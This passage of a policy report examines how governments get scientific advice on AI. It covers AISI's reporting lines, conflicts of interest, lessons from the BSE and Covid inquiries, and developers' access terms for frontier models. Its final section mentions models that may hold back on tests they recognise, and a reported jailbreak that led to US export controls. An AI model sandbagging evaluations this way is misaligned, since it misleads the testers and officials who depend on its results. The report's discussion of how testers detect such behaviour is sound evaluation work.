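The July documents differ slightly on where AISI went. The *Machinery of Government changes* fact sheet says it moves to the Cabinet Office, but the Cabinet Office press release says it moves to the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet. The difference may be loose drafting, because the two bodies overlap. On 30 November, the website on which de Zoete and Burnikell published their letter still described AISI as part of the abolished science department.

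Larger gaps concern who controls the institute. Neither document explains whether AISI's directors answer to the Taskforce, the Cabinet Secretary or a minister. Neither covers who appoints and removes the directors, who may instruct them, or whether anyone can stop them from publishing a result, and neither mentions AISI's independence. The reporting line matters when AISI's staff test a system that the Taskforce wants to buy. They can report to somebody else if AISI is separate from the Taskforce, but if it is in effect a branch, they would be reporting on their own managers' projects.

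The events of November fit either reading. In the 10 Downing Street statement, Burnham offers AISI's expertise to AI companies for "independent evaluation" of their models, and to other countries too. Here "independent" means independent of the companies, which do not own or manage the institute, but not necessarily of ministers. A prime minister who can commit AISI's staff to new work in a press release clearly has considerable influence over it, though its directors may well have agreed to the commitments beforehand.

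Parliament also has only weak control over the institute. Liam Byrne (2026), in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, complained to AISI's director that his committee had asked for a meeting in July and waited almost two months for a date, which fell in a parliamentary recess. One slow reply during a summer of reorganisation is weak evidence, but the committee had no obvious remedy except to write again.

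The government could fill most of these gaps by publishing a document of a page or two. It would name the official outside the Taskforce to whom AISI's directors answer, and would let ministers choose the institute's priorities but not its methods or findings. AISI would stay near the prime minister, where its November letter had so much effect, and its staff could cite the document when a result is inconvenient.

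### Open competition or personal choice

British departments advertise for their chief scientific advisers. The 2025 announcement of Leung's appointment does not mention a competition or a fixed term. Personal choice has advantages for a post so near the top, because leaders will confide only in people they trust and can appoint them in days. The disadvantages are that leaders choose from people they have already heard of, and that the adviser owes the job to the leader alone.

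The need to fill a post quickly is a weaker reason for skipping a competition than it may seem. Narayan (2026), in *Sovereign AI Fund*, told Parliament in May 2026 that the managing partner of the fund, through which the government invests £500 million in British AI firms, was appointed after a three-month competition. That is a short wait for someone who may stay for years. However, a competition doesn't deal with conflicts of interest, and Narayan was answering a question about the appointee's earlier work in venture capital and her personal connections.

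A reasonable compromise is an open competition that produces a shortlist for the prime minister to choose from. The GCSA could sit on the selection panel, as she does for departmental advisers. The prime minister can still choose someone he can work with, but only from candidates who have met a standard he didn't set.

The length of the term needs a similar balance. Leung spent a little over thirteen months as the prime minister's adviser, compared with the usual three to five years for a departmental chief scientific adviser. Short terms bring in fresh knowledge, which matters a great deal in AI, but an adviser who will need another job within a year has a reason to stay on good terms with likely employers. Renewable terms give whoever decides on renewal leverage over the adviser. A single term of about four years avoids both problems fairly well. The adviser's knowledge will become dated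 over that time, so they also need a few staff who rotate in from AISI and the universities.

### Matt Clifford, ARIA and Anthropic

Even a good process has to find candidates, which is unusually difficult for AI. People learn how companies build frontier models mainly by doing it, and few organisations other than the developers do it at full scale. A government that bars everyone who has worked for a developer will exclude many of the people who could tell it something new. If it admits them, it will get advisers with shares, old friends or future jobs in the companies they assess. CAISSI's first director of 2026 had worked at Anthropic. People also move from government to AI companies. The Next Web lists Rishi Sunak, who launched AISI as prime minister and has since taken roles at Anthropic and Microsoft, and George Osborne, a former chancellor who works for OpenAI.

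Clifford's move to Anthropic in 2026 became the test case. He no longer advised the prime minister, but he still chaired ARIA. The science minister, Chris McDonald (2026), later told Parliament that officials learned on 31 July that Clifford intended to join the company. They assessed the conflict under the code of conduct for board members of public bodies, and in August they agreed safeguards with the department's acting head. Clifford would withdraw from decisions that might benefit Anthropic and would not use what he learned at ARIA to the company's advantage.

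News came out on 2 September that Clifford would be Anthropic's managing director for international affairs and lead its work with governments outside North America, according to The Stack's *UK's ARIA chair and former AI tsar joins Anthropic*. Anthropic pointed out that ARIA's executives, not its chair, decide on purchases and on spending within programmes, Figueiredo (2026) reported in *Anthropic insists job for UK innovation agency chair won't cause any conflict*. This was relevant because ARIA already held a commercial licence with Anthropic, as it did with other AI suppliers.

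Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, wrote to Narayan two days later. In her letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), she called the arrangement "a clear conflict of interest" and asked what assessment officials had made before approving it. She also asked whether the government would ever consider a conflict too serious for recusal (withdrawal from particular decisions) and require a change of role. Clifford decided on 6 September to resign and announced it the next day, saying he did not want his new job to distract from ARIA's work. The Guardian reported, according to The Next Web, that pressure from senior MPs had forced him out. The two accounts are compatible, and nobody has accused him of impropriety.

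Byrne's Business and Trade Committee then sent its own questions in *Resignation of Matt Clifford as Chair of ARIA* (2026). Byrne asked what criteria the department had applied, whether it had considered how the arrangement would look to the public, and whether it would publish its assessment. He also asked whether the government would review its rules on moves between senior policy jobs and large technology companies.

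McDonald replied to Onwurah on 18 September that Clifford would stay until 6 November, under tighter conditions, while the department looked for a successor. Clifford had to withdraw from any decision that could shape the wider AI sector in a way that disproportionately benefited Anthropic. ARIA could not agree any partnerships with Anthropic during that time. Clifford could not use the chairmanship to help the company's fundraising or public profile, and ARIA had to report to the department every fortnight on how the conditions were working. McDonald had also asked officials to look at how the department could strengthen its handling of conflicts of interest.

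He did not answer Onwurah's question about when recusal is not enough, and he explained the original approval only by naming the code that officials had followed. The conditions suggest an answer, however. The August safeguards concerned decisions that might benefit Anthropic, and by September they had grown to cover the whole AI sector, the company's publicity and a ban on partnerships. They also restricted ARIA, which could not agree a partnership with a leading AI company because of who its chair was. That is tolerable for two months, but it would be an odd arrangement for a research agency to keep for four years.

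The difficulty would be far greater for an AI adviser. ARIA funds work ranging from neurotechnology to climate science, so its chair can withdraw from decisions about AI and still have plenty to do. A chief scientific adviser for AI who withdrew from every decision that might affect the AI sector would have no work left. A workable rule is that anyone whose recusal would exclude them from a substantial part of the post's main duties must choose between the two jobs.

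### Ireland's merged post

A conflict of interest can also come from another public job. Ireland created the post of chief scientific adviser in 2004. The adviser was to work independently of departments and report to a cabinet committee. When the second adviser, Patrick Cunningham, retired in 2012, the government abolished the separate office and gave the title to Mark Ferguson, who was already director general of Science Foundation Ireland, the country's main funder of research in science and engineering. He held both jobs until 2022.

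The merger made some sense because it was cheap and the head of a research funder knows who is working on what. But a government needs its adviser to judge whether it is spending its research money well, and Ferguson was spending a large part of that money. Researchers who thought the foundation had its priorities wrong would have had to say so to the man who ran it. The conflict did not involve private gain, and disclosure would have added nothing because everyone already knew he held both jobs. Recusal would have prevented him from advising on research funding, a subject on which governments regularly want advice.

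Irish academics and politicians objected to the arrangement for years, and in 2021 the Royal Irish Academy argued publicly for an independent adviser. Ferguson's approaching departure gave the minister, Simon Harris, an easy opportunity to act. That autumn, with a new head of the foundation on the way, he announced that the adviser's job would become separate again. The new adviser, the geneticist Aoife McLysaght, did not arrive until October 2024, almost three years later, and the post was vacant for about two of those years.

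Ireland has removed the conflict, but McLysaght's post is in the department responsible for higher education and research, whose research policy she may need to question. The original adviser reported to a cabinet committee. Since February 2026 McLysaght has also chaired a National Science Advice Forum, whose first members the minister appointed.

Leung's double role in 2025 resembled Ferguson's, though her institute produced evidence and his gave out grants. She was both the prime minister's adviser on AI and a senior manager at AISI, so his closest expert had a conflict of interest if he wanted to know whether AISI deserved more money or whether its tests were any good. Britain avoids this problem in other fields because the GCSA can give a second opinion. The GCSA could do the same for AI if the prime minister asks her.

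### What the remedies cost

Governments have several ways to deal with ties to companies. They differ a good deal in how much expertise they cost.

| Remedy | What the adviser must do | What it fails to cure | Cost in expertise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Publish shareholdings, past employers and outside income | The bias itself | Almost none |
| Divestment | Sell shares and give up claims to future ones | Old loyalties and hopes of a future job | Deters recent senior staff, who tend to hold the most |
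| Recusal | Withdraw from named decisions | Influence on general policy that affects the same company | Removes the adviser where he or she may know most |
| Cooling-off before the post | Wait between leaving a company and starting | Friendships and habits of thought | High in AI, because knowledge dates quickly |
| Cooling-off after the post | Wait before joining a company | What the adviser still remembers when the wait ends | None in office, but fewer people apply |
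| Mixed panel | Share the work with people who have other ties or none | Interests that most members have in common | Low, but advice comes more slowly |

Disclosing a financial interest takes so little effort that there is no good reason not to do it. Disclosure lets others discount an adviser's advice, but only if they know enough to judge it by other means, and in AI they often don't. Divestment does more because it removes a direct reason to want a company to prosper. But shares that don't trade publicly can be hard to sell, and an employee may have to give up stock worth more than many years of a government salary, so some good candidates will refuse. A government can accept losing them more easily than it can justify having an adviser who owns part of a company whose models they advise on.

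A long cooling-off period before the post would deprive the government of current knowledge, which is the main reason to hire from a developer at all. A cooling-off period after the post has no drawback while the adviser is in office, and it weakens the temptation to favour a future employer. Former advisers need an income while they wait, so a government that wants to attract good candidates should pay them for at least part of that time.

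British checks on jobs taken after leaving office seem to look mainly for favours. *Advice Letter Rishi Sunak Senior Advisor Anthropic PBC* noted that Sunak had met Anthropic once in office, at a roundtable, and that nothing suggested he had made decisions in expectation of the role. This is a sensible test for corruption, but a former adviser may also be valuable to a company for what they know. Tom Brake of the campaign group Unlock Democracy argued, in remarks to the Guardian relayed by The Next Web, that somebody who takes detailed knowledge of AI policy into a private firm soon after leaving government can weaken the state's position later, when it wants to argue for caution. Clifford joined Anthropic about fourteen months after he stopped advising the prime minister, and it is hard for an outsider to judge how much of what he knew was still sensitive by then.

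A mixed panel is the best remedy for the conflicts of interest that remain. Suppose a former Anthropic researcher advises the government on whether an OpenAI model is safe for hospitals. She has no shares and has disclosed everything, but she may still have absorbed her old employer's view of a rival. An academic and a tester from AISI could check her reasoning, so the government wouldn't have to replace her. The panel's members need different ties, because people from several competing developers may disagree about one another's models but all agree that regulation should be light.

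For a full-time AI adviser, a government should require disclosure and divestment, forbid any current job with a developer, and impose a paid waiting period of a year or two after the post. It should hire directly from a developer when the best candidate works there, and limit recusal to decisions about the former employer. These terms will still deter some people. Those with large shareholdings or firm plans to return to a developer are the most likely to refuse, and their advice would also be the hardest to trust.

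## Securing information inside government

A government can make decisions without telling its scientific adviser, even if the adviser is well qualified and the post is close to the prime minister. In July 2020 Patrick Vallance, then GCSA, learned of a scheme to subsidise restaurant meals during the pandemic only when the chancellor announced it. He was briefing the prime minister regularly at the time but had no right to know what the Treasury was planning.

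### How an adviser is left out

Advisers can miss information when they are not invited to the meetings where it is shared. When the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE) first met about Covid-19 on 22 January 2020, the Welsh invitation went to Peter Halligan, the chief scientific adviser for Wales, who did not attend because health was outside his remit. Rob Orford, who advised the Welsh government on health, first attended on 11 February. In Scotland, David Crossman, the chief scientist for health, played no part in the response until March. *Core decision-making and political governance* (Hallett, 2025) reports that he doubted whether he "would have had much traction" if he had been more vocal about his concerns.

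Papers can also arrive late or incomplete. An adviser who gets a forty-page proposal the night before a meeting has time to read it but not to check its figures. In January 2025 Nick Joad, the Ministry of Defence's director of defence science and technology, told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that he had not seen all of the government's defence review, although his science strategy would have to follow from it. The review was unfinished, so there may have been good reasons for this.

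A narrow question is harder to spot because the adviser appears to have been consulted. Suppose a health minister asks whether an AI system reads scans as accurately as a radiologist. The adviser can answer correctly but never get the chance to say that hospitals have no plan for when the system fails.

Ministers can also take the decision in a different forum. In mid-March 2020 the British government set up new ministerial groups to run its pandemic response. Vallance said that for about two months it was "less clear how science advice was feeding into" them, though he still presented advice at Downing Street meetings. A seat in cabinet might not have helped much. The inquiry's summary, reprinted in East Devon Watch's *Covid Inquiry* (2025), describes the cabinet as "largely sidelined".

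Finally, officials can withhold security clearance or restrict what the adviser may see on grounds of nationality. The Ministry of Defence once had to give the nuclear part of its chief scientific adviser's job to someone else because of what Tamsin Mather called a nationality conflict. This could matter a good deal for AI, because AISI works with the intelligence agencies and some of its findings on cyberattacks or weapons are likely to be secret. An adviser without clearance would have to accept AISI's conclusions without seeing the evidence for them.

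Advisers can be denied information by accident, and sometimes for good reasons. When Anne Glover said that the European Commission had often excluded her from essential information, outsiders could not tell how much of this was deliberate. A safeguard that requires proof of bad faith would therefore be of little use.

### The BSE inquiry

Two long British inquiries have examined how ministers used scientific advice. The first concerned BSE, or mad cow disease, a fatal brain disease that government vets identified in cattle in late 1986. In March 1996 ministers announced that it had probably spread to people. Lord Phillips, a judge, led the inquiry with a geneticist and a former civil servant. They took written and oral evidence from the ministers, officials and scientists involved, reviewed the departments' files, and reported in October 2000.

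The BSE Inquiry found that Britain's agriculture ministry restricted the release of information about the disease in the first half of 1987, when wider publicity would have brought in reports of more cases. The ministry did not ask the government's chief medical officer for advice until March 1988. At his suggestion, the government set up a small working party under Richard Southwood, an Oxford zoologist. It reported in February 1989 that the risk to people appeared remote, but that the implications would be extremely serious if this judgement was wrong.

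Ministers and officials then relied on the report for years as though it had settled the question, and overlooked the warning. The inquiry concluded that they had not lied to the public. They believed the risk was remote and were preoccupied with preventing an alarmist reaction. Phillips and his colleagues wanted departments to keep enough expertise of their own to judge a committee's reasoning, and committees to work more openly.

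The BSE case shows that getting advice once is not enough. An adviser might report in January that a model poses little danger, and a minister might still be quoting the report in December, after the developer has replaced the model twice. The adviser needs to see how the government is using earlier advice as well as what it plans to do next.

### What the Covid-19 inquiry found

The second inquiry, led by Heather Hallett, a former judge, is still running. Her November 2025 report on political decision-making covers the four governments of the United Kingdom from January 2020 to May 2022. It draws on witness statements, public hearings and documents from the time, including private notes Vallance wrote in the evenings. These sources are unusually rich, but most witnesses were describing their own conduct several years later, when they knew how events had turned out.

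Hallett judged SAGE's scientific advice to be of high quality. The group met 105 times in just over two years, and more than 350 scientists contributed. Many of the faults that the UK Covid-19 Inquiry identified were in the connection between the scientists and the people they advised.

The questions were often poor. Vallance said ministers and officials asked for things that were "too granular for the evidence that was available", so the modelling group was overwhelmed by requests to test very specific policies. Other requests were too vague to answer until somebody rewrote them, which delayed the advice. Departments also went directly to SAGE's subgroups instead of using the proper channel, sometimes with almost impossible deadlines.

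The scientists did not know what the government was trying to achieve. John Edmunds, one of the modellers, said his group was slow to model lockdowns in detail in early March 2020 because it was unclear whether such radical measures were politically acceptable. Nobody had forbidden the work, but because the modellers were guessing what was politically acceptable, ministers had less analysis of a policy they adopted within weeks.

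Little information came back to the scientists either. James Rubin, who co-chaired the group on behaviour, said its advice "often appeared to disappear into a black hole". In Northern Ireland, ministers didn't receive the minutes of their own scientific advisory group, and the health department passed on the advice in its own words. Hallett criticised this but found no evidence that the ministers had asked for the papers.

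The system improved when the two sides worked more closely. In the summer of 2020, the Government Office for Science and the Cabinet Office's Covid-19 Taskforce began to sort and track requests for advice. From December, the head of the Taskforce attended SAGE meetings, which gave the scientists a better idea of which policies were conceivable.

Hallett recommended that advisory groups should have clear channels for requests, a record of each request and response, and a better understanding of the government's aims, but these proposals are not among her 19 numbered recommendations. The UK government (2026) responded to the report on 25 March 2026, concentrating on the numbered recommendations and leaving the other findings to policy teams. The commissioning of advice could therefore easily get less attention than it deserves.

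### Eat Out to Help Out

Under Eat Out to Help Out, the restaurant scheme that surprised Vallance, the government paid half the cost of meals eaten on the premises, up to £10 a head, from Monday to Wednesday in August 2020. It wanted to save jobs in a sector that employed about two million people and had been shut for over three months. The Treasury's account, published as the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *The Eat Out To Help Out Scheme and VAT Relief For Hospitality* (2026), traces the decision almost day by day.

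| Date in 2020 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19 May | Treasury officials advise the chancellor, Rishi Sunak, to consider temporary price cuts in the worst-hit sectors |
| 1 June | Officials favour vouchers for restaurants, cafes and pubs, and note that a second wave could close these places again |
| 29 June | Sunak settles the £10 limit and the days of the week, and wants advice from behavioural experts on which discount would attract more diners |
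| 3 and 5 July | A senior official in the prime minister's private office receives drafts that describe the scheme |
| 6 and 7 July | The tax authority's accounting officer asks Sunak for a written instruction to run the scheme, and he signs one |
| 8 July | Sunak announces the scheme in Parliament, having briefed the cabinet |
| 3 August | The scheme begins |

The Treasury confirms that it neither sought nor received scientific advice about the virus in connection with the scheme, and that it did not consult SAGE. Officials understood that the virus could ruin the scheme, but the Treasury made no specific assessment of how the scheme might affect transmission.

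The chief advisers' evidence is consistent with this account. Vallance said scientists did not know about the scheme until it was announced and that the increased risk of transmission would have been "obvious" (BBC, *Scientists not consulted on Eat Out to Help Out*). Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer, said he was never told about it and should have been (Kirby, 2023, *Whitty never told about Eat Out to Help Out*). Jonathan Van-Tam, one of Whitty's deputies, also said nobody had consulted him. The inquiry's lead counsel told Sunak that all three would have warned that the scheme was highly likely to increase transmission.

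Boris Johnson, then prime minister, said he would have been "perplexed" if the scheme had somehow got past the advisers, according to PoliticsHome. If he assumed that somebody else had checked with them, nothing in the process would have corrected that assumption. His office had the drafts for only a few days, and the drafts did not have to show whether a scientist had seen them.

Sunak's main reply was that no new advice was needed. Civil Service World's *Sunak says expert advice ‘not needed’ for Eat Out to Help Out* reported that he called the scheme a "micro policy" for using capacity that scientists had already said restaurants could safely provide. The Treasury argued that restaurants still had to follow the public health rules, on which experts had advised, and that SAGE's remit did not cover economic support. The BBC reported that Sunak also did not recall any pushback from scientists.

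This is partly right. A finance ministry can't send every tax change to an epidemiologist, and the advisers had almost four weeks to object between the announcement and the first subsidised meal. But the safety of an open restaurant depends partly on how many people go there. The Treasury had polling from June in which 52% of people said they would not be willing to visit a pub, bar or restaurant and 34% said they would. The scheme was meant to change the minds of the unwilling, so advice on reopening did not settle whether it was wise to pay people to go. By the time the scientists heard of it, Sunak had promised it to Parliament and restaurants were about to register, so acting on an objection would have meant reversing a public commitment.

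The Treasury's explanation, that it saw the scheme as economic policy and followed its usual procedure, is enough to account for what happened. Vallance's diary for 2 July, reported by The Independent, suggests something worse than an oversight, because it records Sunak saying that the government should concentrate on handling the scientists rather than the virus. But this is one man's private note of a remark, and it doesn't establish that the Treasury concealed the scheme.

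Hallett found that the scheme was "devised in the absence of any scientific advice" and undermined public health messaging, according to the BBC. How much harm it did is less certain. Vallance thought it highly likely that it had increased deaths, and openDemocracy reported that academics had since linked it to the second wave that autumn. Sunak denies that it caused the second wave and says it prevented "devastating" job losses, the BBC reported. He chose to go ahead without an estimate of the risk, though he may be right that the jobs were worth it.

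The written instruction of 7 July shows that the government already had a way to check a rushed decision. An accounting officer, who answers for how a department spends its money, must ask for a ministerial direction when a proposal's value for money is in doubt. The direction makes the minister take responsibility in writing. The scheme went through this check in two days during an emergency. There was no comparable check on its likely effect on infection, which was at least as important as its value for money.

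### Six safeguards

An AI adviser needs six protections against being left out in this way. They work best together, because a government can bypass any one of them fairly easily.

1. **A standing right to attend.** The chief medical officer for Wales came close to having this in the pandemic. From March 2020 he regularly attended the Welsh cabinet, and his written advice went into its papers. The Council for Science and Technology has regular meetings with the prime minister under its published ways of working. By contrast, when the Starmer government created boards for its five "missions", Angela McLean had to write to the officials in charge to ask for a chief scientific adviser on each. A right to attend should cover a subject and not just a named committee, because ministers can always create another committee. An AI adviser should have a seat in Burnham's cabinet committee on AI and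 in any other meeting where ministers decide the same questions.

2. **Sight of draft submissions.** A submission is the paper in which officials set out a minister's options. Access to these papers would have brought Eat Out to Help Out to Vallance's attention in May or June, when the Treasury was still choosing between vouchers, debit cards and a tax cut. The Council for Science and Technology has a weaker version, in which the GCSA helps it to get information from government. That depends on the GCSA knowing what to ask for. It would be better to add a line to the standard form for submissions, stating whether the adviser has seen the draft and what he or she thought of it. The Treasury's paper of 30 June already included a detailed assessment of the scheme's effects on disabled people, ethnic minorities and other groups, so a short scientific comment would hardly have been a great burden.

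3. **A duty to consult before defined decisions.** British ministers must consult the Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs before they change the legal classification of a drug, and the European Commission owes Euratom's scientific committee a similar duty. For AI, the list might include using a system to decide on people's benefits or medical treatment, connecting one to the power grid, or signing an agreement with a developer. The law should define these decisions by their effects. A duty to consult on "health measures" would have missed Eat Out to Help Out, because the Treasury regarded it as economic policy. A duty that covered any measure intended to bring more people together indoors would have caught it. In an emergency, ministers could act first and consult within a few days.

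4. **A right to raise questions unasked.** The Council for Science and Technology can suggest its own topics, though it asks whether the prime minister is interested before deciding to do more work. Scotland's Covid-19 advisory group went further and gave unrequested advice eight times, on subjects from testing to the communication of risk. Its chair thought this was one of its strengths. The GCSA already has a duty to advise without being asked, but that was no help to Vallance with a scheme he had not heard of. The right is worth much more to an adviser who also sees the drafts.

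5. **Clearance for the adviser and at least one deputy.** Northern Ireland's experience shows why one person is too few. Ian Young, the health department's chief scientific adviser, was on sick leave from 12 February to 23 March 2020, the weeks in which the pandemic reached the United Kingdom. Other officials observed SAGE, but nobody turned its papers into a summary for ministers. In England, Whitty had three deputies. Officials should complete the security checks before an AI adviser starts work. If the adviser's nationality rules out part of the job, as it did at the Ministry of Defence, the government should name the person who will cover it.

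6. **A log of refused requests.** The tracking system of 2020 is the nearest model, but it recorded what government asked of scientists. An access log would record what the adviser asked government for, who refused or delayed it, for how long and why. The adviser could publish the totals each year and show the details to a parliamentary committee in private. One late paper proves nothing, but thirty from the same department would be hard to explain away. A log also lets an adviser complain while still in office, with dates, which Glover was not in a position to do.

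If a government will accept only two of these, it should choose the right to see drafts and the duty to consult, because those would have been the most likely to change the events of 2020. The log comes next, because it takes almost no work to keep and shows whether the other rights are working.

### The case against wide access

Ministers have reasons to keep their plans to a small group. A leaked tax change can move markets, and people who expect leaks stop writing things down, which leaves an adviser even less to read. But when the Treasury was planning Eat Out to Help Out in June 2020, its officials discussed possible schemes with card companies and consulted Henry Dimbleby, an expert on the hospitality business. Telling Vallance would have added only one more person, who already handled government secrets. Edmunds said that Vallance and Whitty were "scrupulous" about not passing on to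 SAGE what they heard inside government. The risk of leaks is a good reason to give access only to the adviser and a deputy until ministers are ready to include the wider committee.

Consultation also takes time. Graham Medley, who co-chaired the modelling group, estimated that SAGE's method of agreeing a common view added at most two days. The Treasury spent fifty days on the restaurant scheme between its first paper and the announcement, so it had ample time to consult. Delay becomes a problem if every department has to consult on everything. An adviser who works two days a week, as Mather did, could not read every paper that mentions AI, and important requests would be hard to find among many trivial ones. The list of decisions should therefore be short.

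The harder objection is that access draws advisers into politics. Advisers who hear about a minister's difficulties every week may begin to recommend what they think the minister can accept. Ministers may also use advisers to deflect blame. British ministers used some version of "following the science" at 15 of the 30 press conferences held between 17 March and 17 April 2020, often with their advisers standing beside them. Hallett thought this blurred who was responsible for the decisions and might have contributed to the abuse that scientists received.

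Keeping advisers at a distance didn't keep politics out of their work. Edmunds and his colleagues held back on modelling lockdowns because they were guessing what ministers would tolerate, and a clear statement of the government's aims might have made that unnecessary. The danger of giving advisers access comes mostly from the duties attached to it. An AI adviser can read the drafts, attend the discussion and give a written opinion without voting on the policy or defending it to the press. The adviser will still lose some distance from government, and a minister who is determined to hide behind an adviser can still try. That is less harmful than leaving the adviser to learn of the government's decisions from a speech in Parliament.

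## Securing information from AI developers

Even an adviser who reads every government paper on AI may know little about the newest models, because officials often don't know what the developers know. A prime minister can order a department to hand over its files, but governments have much less power over companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Advisers therefore depend on what developers agree to show them, or on a few laws that have only recently come into force.

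### Why the public product is not enough

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of one model. Claude Mythos 5 went to a small group of organisations for defensive cybersecurity work. Claude Fable 5, for the general public, had much stronger safeguards. As Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains, these include classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that monitor each conversation and block requests related to hacking. The company deliberately set them to block many harmless requests too. When a classifier that it added later that month blocks a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Someone who tested hacking skills only on Fable 5 could therefore learn a good deal about the classifiers and Opus 4.8, but very little about Mythos 5.

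If a model completes 3 of 100 hacking tasks with its safeguards on and 60 with them off, the first figure is a fair guide to what an ordinary customer can do with it while the safeguards hold. The second is closer to what someone could do with a stolen copy or after getting around the safeguards. An adviser needs both figures but can get only the first by testing the public product.

| Level of access | What the tester gets | What the tester can conclude | What stays unknown |
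|---|---|---|---|
| Public product | The same app or connection as any customer | How the product behaves for ordinary users | What the model can do without its safeguards |
| Before release | A private connection, days or weeks before the launch | Whether there is a reason to delay the launch or add safeguards | Whether the company changes the model afterwards |
| Safeguards off | A version without filters and, ideally, without training to refuse | Roughly how much harm the model could help to do | How easily real users could get past the safeguards |
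| Inside the model | Its written reasoning, the chance to retrain it, or its weights, the numbers that training produces | Whether a low score reflects a lack of ability | How the company uses the model |
| Company records | Facts about training and internal use, the company's own test results, and incident reports | What has already gone wrong, and what the company knew | Whether the records are complete |

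The deeper levels of access matter because a low score is weaker evidence than a high one. A model that breaks into a practice network has shown the ability to do so, but one that fails may lack the ability, may have needed better tools or more time, or may have held back because it recognised the test. Testers who can read the model's reasoning sometimes find signs that it held back. They can also fine-tune the model, which means training it a little further on examples of the task. If it succeeds after a few hours of this, it probably already had the ability.

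Testing a model doesn't show how its developer uses it. AISI's directors warned Burnham that companies run their strongest models internally for months before release, so an adviser needs to know which unreleased models a company is using and what those models can access. The developer's own test results are also valuable, because it can repeat a test every week during training, while an outside tester may get only two weeks. But the company chooses which results to show, so the adviser should ask for a list of all the tests it ran.

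Advisers can leave these tests to others, but they need to know what access the testers had and for how long. A finding of no dangerous capability is much stronger evidence after a month of testing with the safeguards off than after three days with them on.

### Access by agreement

Britain relies on AI developers' goodwill for information. Narayan told Parliament in October 2025 that the AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models "in voluntary collaboration" with developers and had tested more than 30 since November 2023, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). On its website, AISI has described having access to leading models before release and "privileged access" to how companies develop them. For a while this worked very well. On 16 June 2026 a minister told the House of Lords that AISI was one of only a few organisations that had access to both Mythos and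 Fable before their release (Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026)).

Less than three months later, on 1 September, Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without giving it to AISI, although American testers had it. Henry de Zoete, AISI's director, told Byrne's committee that no organisation outside the United States had access. Later that month Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked Anthropic and OpenAI not to share their newest models with AISI until American officials had tested them. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* quotes a senior US official, who said that "they're American companies" and that this had been the policy with every new frontier model. According to enikos.gr's *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν*, Anthropic seemed to have complied but would not comment.

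The official's claim is hard to reconcile with what happened in June, when AISI had Anthropic's models before their release, unless American testers had them even earlier. AISI also tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its launch, so it has not lost all access. The reported request was for a delay rather than a ban, but a test that starts after the launch can't affect the decision to launch, and AISI could do nothing about the delay except ask. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reported fears in Britain that Washington would become the only reviewer of frontier AI.

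AISI's staff receive whatever the companies provide. A British chief scientific adviser may see the results if AISI shares them, but has no published right to them. Developers usually attach confidentiality terms to such access, so an agreement should name the adviser and a deputy among the people who may read the results. Otherwise AISI may be unable to show good evidence to the person who advises the cabinet.

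The American arrangement is also voluntary. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order under which developers may give the federal government their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. Officials had finished the framework for testing these models by early August but kept it confidential. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that neither the government nor the companies have to release the results or say who took part. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had submitted its Astra model, and he called the process productive.

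Groups on the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework, and *Transparency concerns plague AI assessment work in US* (Whitford, 2026) found that technology companies were also worried about the secrecy. Anthropic says it discussed the approach behind the order with several parts of government, including CAISSI and the Office of Science and Technology Policy. The president's science adviser may well see the test results as a result, but outsiders cannot check whether the framework guarantees this. Advisers to allied governments will see only what the US government shares with them.

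### The export controls of June 2026

Ten days after Trump signed the order, his government showed how much pressure it could put on a developer even without an AI licensing law. On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, requiring it to get a licence before giving Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to any foreign national anywhere, including its own employees. The letter threatened criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic could not reliably check its customers' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

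In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published that evening, Anthropic complained that the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company understood that the government had heard of a jailbreak, a way of getting a model past its safeguards. It said it had received only verbal evidence, and that the technique amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws in it. According to a source familiar with the company, cited in Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026), Anthropic had 90 minutes to withdraw the models and had received no earlier warning of a threat to national security.

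David Sacks, by then an adviser to Trump and no longer his AI czar, gave a different account the next day. He wrote that the government had told Anthropic about the jailbreak, and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called it minor and refused to fix it. Someone close to the company denied this, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls*. Lutnick's letter also mentioned the danger that military intelligence services in China, Russia or elsewhere might use the models, according to The Straits Times' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, a Bloomberg report in Business Standard, says that he gave no basis for the restrictions but cited export laws about such uses. The two reports are compatible if Lutnick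 named the danger that the law requires but gave no evidence for it.

Semafor's report, *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026), gives two reasons for the government's action: the jailbreak, and a suspicion that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. The suspicion came from one unnamed person, and Anthropic said that officials had never raised it. One account of the episode cites Semafor for the claim that the government acted because Anthropic had refused it unfettered access to the models, but the report does not support that claim.

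The story about unfettered access may come from an older dispute. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) recalls that in February Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, after the company refused contract terms that would have let the Pentagon use them "for any lawful purpose". *License to model* (HSF Kramer, 2026) uses the phrase "unfettered access" to describe what the government wants for its own use of AI, including in warfare. Some of the people Kahn quotes thought the June order was a further punishment. Sacks denied any connection, and outsiders cannot settle the question. But a refusal to let the government examine the models is an unlikely cause of the order, because someone close to the company told Reuters that officials had tested Fable 5 before its release and approved it.

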